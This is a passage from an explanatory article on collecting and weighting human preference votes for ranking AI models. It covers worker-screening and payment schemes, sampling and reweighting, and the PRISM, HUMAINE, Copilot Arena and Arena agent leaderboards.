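They then compared these golden questions with ordinary attention checks, which contain an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. For each type of check, they separated people who got every one right from people who missed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining questions. The gap was larger with the golden questions, so those questions were better at identifying reliable workers. This is useful evidence for screening, although 90 people is a small sample. It does not establish that a bonus makes the same worker try harder, which would require comparing people offered bonuses with people who were not.

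Easy comparisons also don't show whether a worker makes an effort when both answers are good, and those comparisons decide the top of a leaderboard. The worker may have spotted a terrible answer at a glance.

### Paying people for agreement

Peer prediction pays each person according to how their report relates to other people's, so unlike golden questions, it does not need a known answer. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser.

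The simplest scheme pays two people when they agree. A rater who prefers a short answer but expects 70% of others to choose the long one can then expect to be paid more often for choosing the long one than for answering truthfully. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who marks a weak paper as acceptable because they expect colleagues to accept nearly every paper.

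*Carrot and Stick* (2024) avoids this with a bonus and a penalty. Suppose three raters judge answers A, B and C to the same prompt. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cleo compares C with A. If Ana votes for A, she gains a dollar if Ben prefers C to B and loses a dollar if Cleo prefers C to A. If she votes for B, she gains a dollar if Ben prefers B to C and loses a dollar if Cleo prefers A to C.

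The scheme assumes that if A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. Suppose Ana thinks A is better and therefore expects C to beat B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. Voting for A earns her 20 cents on average, and voting for B loses her 20 cents. Voting at random earns nothing on average, so she also has a reason to read the answers.

Chen, Feng and colleagues return to paying for simple agreement but ask for rankings. A rater puts several answers in order and earns money for every pair that a randomly chosen peer ordered the same way. The researchers assume that the answers have one true order, that each rater sees it imperfectly, and that no answer is favoured in advance. Under these conditions, a peer is more likely to agree than disagree with a rater's honest ordering of any pair. Honest ranking then gives the best chance of reaching any given level of pay,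 so it suits both cautious and risk-seeking workers.

Raters could defeat the scheme by all agreeing to rank the left-hand answer first. Shuffling the answers separately for each rater prevents this, but raters could still settle on ranking the longest answer first.

Tests of both schemes have used simulated rankings or existing records, including a dataset of people's sushi preferences. These tests are good evidence of how much honest reports would earn, but they don't show whether real workers understand the payments well enough to respond to them. The schemes also need several people to judge answers to the same prompt, but on a site like Arena, where visitors bring their own questions, usually only one person sees each pair of answers.

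### When people honestly disagree

Both methods can penalize honest people with unusual taste. Suppose careful readers split 60–40 on a golden question because some like a brief answer and others want detail. A careful reader who always prefers the minority's choice would earn more by flipping a coin. On average, a careful reader's advantage over a guesser in matching the expected answer falls from 40 percentage points to 10. If 10% of answers are checked, the bonus must then exceed $20 per correct answer instead of $5.

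Paying participants when they agree with a random peer fails under the same 60/40 split. Someone in the minority matches the peer 40% of the time by telling the truth and 60% of the time by voting against their own taste. At first they may not know that their taste is unusual, and their own reaction would then still be a reasonable guide to other people's. After enough missed payments, though, they may learn to vote for what they think others like. The data would then show more agreement than exists, which is a serious fault if the purpose is to find out whether groups prefer different models.

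Golden questions, which have a preset correct answer, can penalise people for unusual tastes. This problem is smaller for questions of fact or working code, where most disagreement is error. For matters of taste, a collector can limit golden questions to those where one answer is plainly broken or irrelevant. A collector can also ask the same person the same question twice, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. This compares people only with themselves, so it doesn't penalise unusual tastes, but someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every time.

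### Does higher pay buy better votes?

Higher pay does not always produce better work. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, completed more tasks when offered higher rates but did not do them more accurately. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for quality improved some kinds of work, including proofreading, if the payment was large enough and extra effort could improve the result.

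Neither experiment used preference votes, but the second suggests that a bonus might help when extra effort improves a rater's judgment. Raters who try harder can find a false claim in a medical answer, but extra effort may add very little when they choose between two poems.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

Paid workers can also use a language model to do the task for them. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% had used a language model. In a later study on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at around 30%. Asking people not to use language models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling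 copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

These figures come from writing tasks and don't measure how many people delegate votes. A vote takes much less work than a summary, so there is less to gain by delegating it. A delegated vote is also harder to detect, because a click contains no text for a classifier to examine.

Ordinary attention checks offer little protection against workers who use AI to answer for them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Golden questions may not work much better. Liu and colleagues chose theirs because a reward model gave high-confidence answers to them, so another AI model would probably get most of them right too. A worker could therefore earn the bonus while submitting a chatbot's preferences for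 every comparison.

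## How can a sample be made to represent a population?

A collector who pays participants can choose whom to invite, but those people still choose whether to take part. Someone who dislikes chatbots will probably ignore the invitation, and someone who has never joined a research panel won't see it. This self-selection biases a ranking whenever the people who take part prefer different models from the people who don't. Survey researchers mainly address it by recruiting planned numbers of people from each group or by giving some groups' answers more weight afterwards.

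### Why more answers do not help

The damage from self-selection is usually hard to measure, because nobody knows what the missing people would have said. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since officials counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official figures. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, overestimated it by 14 points. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by about four points.

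Bradley and colleagues explain the errors with a formula that holds for any survey average:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N - n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between what people would answer and whether the survey records their answer. In a random sample it is very close to zero. The United States had about 255 million adults, so for the Facebook survey the square root is about 32, and σ was about 0.49. A correlation of 0.011 would therefore produce an error of 17 points. In April, a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have been about as accurate as the Facebook survey. More answers from the same source would mostly have narrowed the margin of error around an inaccurate estimate.

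The designers of one of the criticised surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can summarise whether a survey suits every purpose, and that theirs was useful for tracking trends. This defence is reasonable in principle, because a biased sample can still detect a change if the bias stays constant. But the bias did not stay constant in this case, as Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

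Preference leaderboards have no equivalent of the official dose count, because nobody has recorded which model every adult in a country prefers. Their error from self-selection could be small or large, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Recruiting by group

For a stratified sample, the collector divides the target population into groups, called strata, and recruits a fixed number of people from each. If young and old people prefer different models, fixing the numbers keeps the result from shifting because too many young people happened to take part.

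The collector also has to decide how large each group should be. Recruiting in proportion to the population gives a good overall average but imprecise estimates for small groups. In a proportional sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population has 50 members, and a win rate based on 50 votes has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Recruiting 200 members reduces the margin to about seven points, but the group is then heavily over-represented in the total, which the analyst has to correct for later.

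A quota fixes how many older people take part, but not which ones. In textbook stratified sampling, the researcher draws people at random within each group. On an online panel, the places usually go to members who see the study and want to do it. A quota of 300 people over 55 may therefore be filled entirely by unusually keen computer users.

### Reweighting the votes

Post-stratification corrects for an unrepresentative sample after the votes are in. The analyst calculates the result within each group and then averages the groups in proportion to their shares of the target population. For example, if 1,000 people each compare model A with model B once, and the sample is much younger than the population, weighting by age group reduces the influence of younger people's votes and increases that of older people's.

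| Age band | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight per vote | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 35–54 | 25% | 35% | 1.40 | 50% |
| 55 and over | 15% | 35% | 2.33 | 40% |

Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A's raw win rate is 0.60 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 40% = 54.5%, so A appears to be preferred. With the population's shares, A's win rate is 0.30 × 60% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.35 × 40% = 49.5%, and B is slightly ahead. On Arena's scale, A's lead of about 31 points becomes a deficit of three or four.

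Reweighting has a cost, because the result now leans heavily on the 150 older voters, each of whom has nearly five times the influence of a young one. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}$$

*CV* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, its square is 0.457, so 1,000 weighted votes are about as precise as 686 unweighted ones. The margin of error grows from about 3.1 points to 3.7. After reweighting, the two models are too close to separate, although the raw figures seemed to show a clear preference for A.

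Planned recruitment can avoid most of this loss. If the collector had recruited equal numbers from the three age bands, the weights would have been nearly equal and 1,000 votes would have been worth about 995. Equal groups lose more precision when the population's groups differ greatly in size. If a population is split 60/20/15/5 and the collector recruits equal numbers from all four groups, 1,000 votes are worth only about 588 for estimating the national average, although they are very useful for comparing the groups.

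Copying the answers of under-represented people has much the same effect as giving those answers more weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested copying in simulations where a model learned from people's judgments of offensive language and hate speech. An unrepresentative pool of judges hardly affected how often the model chose the right label, but it worsened calibration, which is how closely the model's probability for each label matches the share of people who would choose it. Copying corrected most of that problem. Similarly, a leaderboard based on an unrepresentative sample could place the right model first but show the wrong margin.

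### Differences nobody measured

Post-stratification assumes that, within each group, the people who voted resemble those who did not. Suppose that 90% of the over-55s who voted in the example use chatbots regularly, compared with 30% of over-55s in the population. If regular users in this age band choose A 42% of the time and the rest choose it 22% of the time, the sample gives 40% for the band, as in the table, but the true population figure is 28%. Post-stratification by age then gives an overall win rate of 49.5%, when it should be 45.3%. An analyst who recorded only age cannot detect this error, and weighting the older voters more heavily increases the influence of a group in which regular users are overrepresented.

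The vaccine surveys had this problem. The Household Pulse weighted its answers by age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, but its estimate of vaccination in late May was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance was part of the reason, since it was related both to whether people got vaccinated and to whether they answered surveys. Neither large survey had asked about it.

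To check how much the weights contributed, they also reweighted one week of the Axios–Ipsos data by age and gender alone, the main variables that the Facebook survey used. This made the estimate one point worse, leaving it two points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the Axios–Ipsos survey's advantage therefore came from recruitment. Ipsos had drawn its panel from a list of postal addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to people who had none.

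### PRISM: who gets to choose the model?

Arena's public votes can't be corrected this way, because the site doesn't ask voters for their age or background. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected preferences from 1,500 people on Prolific and linked every rating to a detailed survey of the person who gave it. The participants, who were born in 75 countries, earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

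Kirk and colleagues recruited samples of 300 people in each of the UK and the US to match simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they set up 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of people. Otherwise, the countries with the most active Prolific workers would have dominated the sample.

Participants first described themselves and said how they wanted a language model to behave. Each was then asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". To capture the strength of each preference, the slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Participants held 8,011 conversations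 in total.

The rankings varied by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia and PaLM 2 four places lower in the US. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random. A model may also rank lower in one region because people there ask about subjects it handles badly. The researchers reduced this problem by using only participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation.

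In their most direct test of sampling, they supposed that a small panel would choose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US sample and found each panel's favourite by average rating. They checked how well that model suited the whole sample, and repeated the test for the UK. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less. In the US, panels of 100 men also made worse choices for the whole population than representative panels of the same size.

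Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US sample as a whole slightly better than the choices of representative panels did, but were worse for people who were not white. A good average, even over the right population, can therefore hide a loss to a minority. The most popular model in the US was the favourite in fewer than half (45%) of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three others.

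Other researchers have since used PRISM's records to test whether representative data also produces better models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared training on all of PRISM's raters with training on a small panel selected to match the US population. It also tested weighting every rater by their chance of selection for such a panel. Both alternatives beat the unweighted full pool, and the advantage grew with model size.

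A sample that matches the population's demographics may still misrepresent some of its preferences. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that PRISM participants tended to prefer answers that sounded less human, and that the strength of this preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. If a panel attracted too many people who dislike human-sounding answers, matching it to the census would not correct the imbalance.

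### HUMAINE: 22 groups in two countries

PRISM had too few participants to rank models reliably within small groups. HUMAINE, a later project, recruited about 15 times as many, but only from the UK and the US. Its paper, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), reports results from 23,404 Prolific participants who compared 28 models.

The researchers set up 22 overlapping groups:

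| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Asian, Hispanic | White, Black, Asian, Other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belonged to three groups and could take part once for each, with full pay each time. Within each group, an algorithm mostly paired models when the winner seemed hard to predict.

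Participants picked their own topic and sent each message to both anonymous models at once. They had to send at least three messages before they could judge, and the median conversation had six turns. They then answered five questions by choosing model A, model B or a tie. Four questions compared the models on task performance and reasoning, on communication style, on how smoothly the conversation adapted, and on trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asked for an overall winner.

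The four specific questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 scales. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers merged them. For example, people barely distinguished between how well a model did a task and how well it reasoned.

The pay was £9 an hour and the median session lasted about 15 minutes, so a comparison cost a little over £2. The dataset contains 119,890 answers, or about 24,000 comparisons at five answers each, which would have cost roughly £53,000 in wages. There is barely more than one comparison per participant, which suggests either that few people returned or that the reported number of participants counts some people more than once.

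A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, checked for one-word messages, repeated pasting and abrupt changes of subject. It warned people who seemed to be making little effort, and three warnings led to removal. Less than 1.6% of the sample was removed. The monitor is a reasonable check on what people type, but a person can write sensible messages and then click through all five questions without reading the answers closely, so the low removal rate is only weak evidence of careful judgment.

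### HUMAINE's statistical model

Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to include ties and to let groups differ. When a particular voter compares models *i* and *j*, the advantage of *i* is:

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(d_i - d_j)$$

$$d_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

The baseline score θ describes a model's general popularity. Each *u* is a small bonus or penalty that the model receives from voters in one group, and *d* adds up the three that apply to this voter. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. The advantage then gives the chance of each result:

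$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

A larger ν means more ties. Two equally good models tie about 10% of the time when ν is 0.22 and about 65% when it is 3.7. Each of the five questions has its own ν, baseline scores and adjustments.

For example, suppose A's baseline is 0.10 above B's and ν is 0.22. The adjustment for voters under 35 is 0.20 in A's favour, and the adjustment for those over 55 is 0.30 in B's favour. If ethnicity and politics make no difference, A wins 55% of the time and loses 36% among voters under 35. Among those over 55, A wins 42% and loses 48%.

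With 28 models and 22 groups, some adjustments would look large by chance. The researchers limit this with a hierarchical model, in which all the adjustments for age share a parameter τ that controls their typical size. Ethnicity and politics each have their own τ. If votes differ consistently by age, τ for age rises and allows larger adjustments; otherwise it falls and shrinks every age adjustment towards zero. The starting assumption is that adjustments are small, so a large one needs a good deal of evidence.

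The last step is post-stratification. For each model, the researchers average the group adjustments using each group's share *w* of the population, and add the result to the baseline:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_{g} w_g\, u_{i,g}$$

The sum includes every age, ethnic and political group. This method needs the population's split by age and by ethnicity, but not the number of, say, Asian Reform UK voters over 55. It doesn't need that number because it assumes that the adjustments add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Labour supporter as on a Conservative.

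Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. In the US, age and politics combined almost additively, with interactions accounting for only 7% of the variation in tie rates between combined groups. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, the figure was 50%, but chance could account for much of that because some combined groups were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, provided only 26 comparisons. The check also covers only how often people call a tie, so it doesn't establish whether their preferences between particular models combine additively.

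The weights for politics have a further weakness. Petrova and colleagues describe their population figures as census data, but US census agencies are not allowed to ask about political preference. The weights must therefore come from another source with its own errors, and Bradley and colleagues note that there is no undisputed benchmark for partisanship.

### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, according to the statistical model. This probability accounts for the limited number of votes but not for differences between Prolific's members and other people. DeepSeek's V3 came second, and many lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart.

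Age divided people's preferences more than ethnicity or politics did. The researchers compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

When many models have nearly equal scores, a small change in score can move a model several places, so a difference of 2.8 places may not mean that people liked the models much more or less. But the groups all had similar numbers of comparisons, from 1,848 to 2,636, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age stands out. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the company's account of an earlier version with 27 models, reports that the group differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. The elaborate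 recruitment may therefore have made little difference for someone who only wants to know the most popular model, but it was more informative about models such as Magistral Medium.

Ties were much more common on some of the five questions than on others, at 10% for the overall winner and 65% for trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally trustworthy and safe, but the 65% is poor evidence of that. A conversation about dinner recipes, for example, gives a person little evidence on ethics, and HUMAINE offered no "not applicable" button, so someone who had seen nothing relevant would naturally call a tie. PRISM did provide that option in its questions about specific qualities.

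Older people also called more ties on the overall question (12.5% for over-55s, 9.7% for under-35s). Petrova and colleagues describe this as a 29% rise in indecision, which is correct but makes a gap of 2.8 percentage points sound large.

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to panels like the one they used. Prolific's *Product Updates* presents HUMAINE as expertise that the company now applies to customers' evaluations. The company therefore benefits if readers conclude that open websites are unreliable and recruited panels are better. The dataset is public and others can reanalyse it, so this is no reason to reject the rankings. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later version with 174,000 votes on 33 models. In the subset it analysed, one ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and another 1,392, so the pooled data is still uneven. The commercial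 interest matters more for the claim that the panel is representative, because nobody can check that claim against a true count of preferences.

### Who is still missing?

PRISM and HUMAINE both recruited participants through Prolific, so agreement between their results would not rule out a bias that all Prolific members share. Participants have to be online, to have heard of the site and to be willing to take part for £9 an hour. Some do studies regularly and may be unusually practised at comparing things on a screen.

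Language narrows the pool further. Everyone in PRISM spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. An English-speaking crowdworker in Chile may have more in common with a crowdworker in Britain than with most Chileans. HUMAINE's main study covers two countries. Prolific says on its *HUMAINE* product page that it is expanding the pool to regions including Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, and to "China expat communities". Chinese people living abroad could be useful participants, but they don't represent people in China well. Other panel companies reach further in some respects. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in five countries for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

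### Citizens, users or the people affected?

Even with perfect recruitment, researchers must choose which population to represent, and that choice can change which model wins. In the example with three age bands, 49.5% is the right figure for the country's adults. But if current chatbot users are split 60/25/15 by age, and the voters in each band are typical of the users in that band, then the raw 54.5% is the right figure for current users, and weighting to the census would introduce an error.

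A company choosing a model for its existing customers has good reason to ask current users. It might give more weight to heavy users, since they will read more of the answers. A government that plans to offer an assistant to everyone should want the views of citizens, including those who have never tried one. The group of current users also changes over time. People who don't use today's models because the models serve them badly are left out of a ranking based on use, and developers who follow that ranking have little reason to attract them.

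Some of the people affected by an answer never see the comparison. If a tenant asks for a letter about a broken boiler, the tenant judges the two drafts and the landlord receives one. The tenant may prefer a threatening letter that exaggerates the law. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences and well-being of others, and argues that there must at least be limits on what users can get an assistant to do to other people. No census lists everyone a model's answers will affect, so a collector can't draw a stratified sample of them in the usual way. Sampling them is easier when the model has a narrow use. A hospital, for example, could ask patients as well as nurses to judge draft messages, and report the two results separately.

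*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects aligning an assistant with anyone's preferences as such, whether a user's, a developer's or humanity's. It proposes standards suited to the assistant's role, which everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on. Under this proposal, votes from tenants and landlords could show where they disagree about the letter, but the vote shares would not settle what the assistant ought to write.

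## What changes when votes are collected inside everyday tools?

Some collectors put the comparison inside a tool people already use, and offer two answers when someone needs one. The tool itself is the reward. The prompts come from real work, such as a function a programmer is halfway through writing, whereas a paid panel member has to think of something to ask. People have a reason to choose carefully because they will use the answer they pick, but they also have a reason to choose quickly because they want to get on with the task.

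### Two suggestions in a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. When a programmer pauses for half a second, the extension shows suggested continuations of the code from two models, one above the other. The programmer can press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing if they like neither. The extension counts an acceptance as a vote and then reveals the models' names. Users received no money and had to switch off rival tools such as GitHub Copilot, so the suggestions had to be good enough to replace whatever they used before.

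Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. Many of the other suggestions probably appeared while the programmer was still typing and went unread. The extension had no button for "both are bad", so the votes cover only the moments when at least one suggestion seemed worth accepting.

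Speed mattered a great deal, because people accepted fewer suggestions as the delay grew. The extension held back the faster suggestion until the slower one was ready, so neither model gained by arriving first. This made every pair as slow as its slower member, and the team responded by showing quick pairs more often. The chance of showing models *i* and *j* together was:

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{\theta_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k<l} e^{\theta_{kl}/\tau}}$$

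The team chose the θ values to minimise the expected delay, which it estimated from past response times. A small τ concentrates the comparisons on the fastest pairs, while a large τ spreads them almost evenly. With τ between 5 and 10, the median wait was 1.07 seconds, down from 1.61 seconds under an even spread, and every model still received at least 2,000 votes.

The extension also shuffled which model appeared on top. This was essential because users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. They took a median of six seconds to choose the top suggestion and nine seconds to choose the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude that people were not pressing Tab automatically, but six seconds of reading does not mean that someone compared the two. Many users may have read the top suggestion and accepted it as good enough. The timings fit this explanation. People who chose the bottom suggestion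 took longer when the two were similar, as they would if they were comparing them, but people who chose the top one did not take longer.

Shuffling keeps this habit from favouring any one model, but the habit still hides real differences between models. Suppose model A would beat B 64% of the time if position had no effect, and that when two models are equally good, the one on top wins 86% of the time. A then wins about 92% of battles when it is on top and 22% when it is below, for an average of 57%. Its win rate falls by about as much when paid workers flip a coin on half their comparisons. The published scores imply that Copilot Arena's best model would beat its worst only about 55% of the time. If position affected every pair equally, that win rate would be nearer 61% without the effect.

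### A different ranking from the chat leaderboards

DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ranking, with Codestral close behind and GPT-4o mini last. Chi and colleagues compared this order with other leaderboards using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its overall ranking. It ranged from −0.15 to 0.10 with rankings from three fixed sets of test questions.

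The team attributes the differences to the work people were doing. Every request in Copilot Arena came with existing code, and most asked the model to fill a gap in the middle of it. Only 40% of the coding prompts on Chatbot Arena contained code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap. This explanation is plausible, but the two settings also had different users and interfaces. The correlations are also imprecise. With ten models, a correlation of 0.62 has a confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.9.

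In a more direct test, the team split its own votes by type of task. The win rate differed by more than about 17 percentage points between work on websites or servers and work on algorithms in 14 of the 45 pairs of models. Only three pairs differed that much between Python and other programming languages. Some of the 14 differences are probably noise, since algorithms made up 18% of the data, or around 46 votes per pair.

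Models may also need to be adapted to work inside a tool. Chat models write from beginning to end, and at first they were almost unusable for filling gaps in code. The team asked them to repeat some of the surrounding code and then deleted the repetition. On a separate gap-filling test, this raised the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56% to 73% and of Llama-3.1-70B from 7% to 49%. Without this adaptation, votes in the editor would mainly have measured how well each model handled the format.

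### Comparisons inside consumer apps

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) collects votes inside two apps where people talk with an AI. At random points in a conversation, the system sends the user's latest message to several models, usually ones of similar strength, along with the conversation so far and the app's own instructions. The user then picks the answer they prefer.

The two apps had more than 46,000 active users, and the platform included at least 49 models. After filtering, the team had 501,003 pairwise comparisons from the period up to July 2025. One choice can produce several comparisons, since an answer picked as the best of four counts as beating the other three. Those three results come from the same reader at the same moment, so they provide less independent evidence than three separate votes.

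Wang and colleagues argue that public voting sites mostly attract general questions, which don't represent well what people ask in real applications. Collecting votes at random times, rather than when users choose, supports their claim to realism because the data isn't limited to questions invented to test a chatbot. But the votes come from two apps and are realistic evidence only about those apps. A ranking from a homework helper, for example, could be a poor guide for someone building a travel planner. The team hopes to recruit more apps, which would widen the range of uses but also make the ranking depend on how many votes each app contributes.

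### Arena interrupts its own chats

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of the sessions in its Direct mode, where visitors chat with a single model, into battles between two models chosen at random, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It began counting these votes on 12 May and planned to add those from the previous two months gradually.

Collecting votes inside everyday tools probably brings in votes from people who would not have chosen a battle. These battles start partway through a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder than in ordinary battles, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena discards the battles they skip, so every recorded vote has a winner. As with ordinary battles that end without a vote, some near-ties may go unrecorded.

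Arena found two biases in the new votes. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. For instance, someone who has been chatting with Claude might next see one answer from another Claude model and one from Gemini. They may prefer the Claude answer because it better fits the tone and format of the conversation so far, or because they like how Anthropic's models write and chose Claude for that reason.

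Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry model. A standard way to write the result is:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{left wins})}{P(\text{right wins})} = (\xi_{\text{left}} - \xi_{\text{right}}) + \beta D + \gamma S$$

*D* is 1 for a battle in a direct chat and 0 for an ordinary battle. *S* is 1 if only the left-hand model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only the right-hand model does, and 0 otherwise. β and γ are estimated together with the models' scores.

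Suppose β is 0.2 and γ is 0.3. If two models are equally good, the one on the left wins 55% of direct-chat battles, or 62% if it also comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The calculation can separate these effects from quality because the same models appear in different situations. If models tend to do better on the left, the calculation attributes the extra wins to β rather than to any model's score. Likewise, a Claude model sometimes continues a conversation that Claude began and sometimes one that Gemini began, and the difference in its results helps to estimate γ.

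The company term affects the ranking more than the left-hand term does. If Arena shuffles the sides, the left-hand advantage falls about equally on every model, but the company advantage goes mostly to firms whose models people already choose. Suppose two models are equally good, and a model from the first one's company wrote the earlier turns in half of their battles, while no model from the second one's company did. With γ at 0.3, the first model would win 54% of the time and, without the correction, would appear to lead by about 26 points.

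Using a single γ assumes that the advantage is the same size for every company. If one company's models are unusually good at continuing their own conversations, the correction removes only part of that company's advantage. The correction may also remove some genuine preference. That is reasonable in a ranking for people who haven't yet chosen a model, but a company studying its existing customers might want to keep that preference.

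Chi and colleagues used the same technique to adjust for the length and delay of code suggestions, and the adjustment barely changed their ranking. They did not adjust for position, even though position bias was strong.

### Agent Arena: scoring what people do

Comparing two answers becomes impractical when the task takes an hour. Someone who asked for a working website would have to test two of them. Agents are models that carry out long tasks like this with tools such as web search and a command line. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that doesn't require anyone to compare two results.

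As Arena (2026) explains to users, Agent Mode assigns each session to one model at random and never reveals its name. Arena then looks for signals of success or failure in the session's record. The launch post by Arena (2026) defined five such signals, and Arena had changed four of them by late November. In the table, "bash" is the program that runs the agent's commands.

| Signal in June | What it measured | Later change |
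|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | whether a user's messages contained more praise than complaint | none |
| Steerability | whether the user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | now covers turns that needed no correction |
| Bash recovery | how many further commands the agent needed after an error | now measures errors per command |
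| Tool hallucination | whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | retired |

Because chance decides who gets which model, the users of each model should be alike on average, and Arena can compare their results directly. For each signal, model *a*'s score is the difference between its average result and the average across all *M* models:

$$\text{effect}_a = E[Y \mid a] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{b=1}^{M} E[Y \mid b]$$

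If users approve 70% of the tasks that model *a* completes and the average across models is 62%, the effect of *a* is 8 percentage points. The calculation corrects for some models appearing more often than others and gives recent sessions more weight. Arena then averages the signals, weighting each equally.

In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Code writing was the most common type, at 17.5%. By 18 November, the overall index covered more than 10.9 million sessions, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements.

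Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start of a session, but the model can still affect who gives feedback. Suppose model A satisfies 80 of every 100 users, model B satisfies 70, and 30% of dissatisfied users click "disapprove". If 10% of B's satisfied users click "approve", B gets seven approvals and nine disapprovals, an approval rate of 44%. If A finishes sooner and only 5% of its satisfied users stay to click, it gets four approvals and six disapprovals, or 40%, so the better model has the lower score. Arena may also switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail, and the comparison stays fair only if that failure still counts against the original model.

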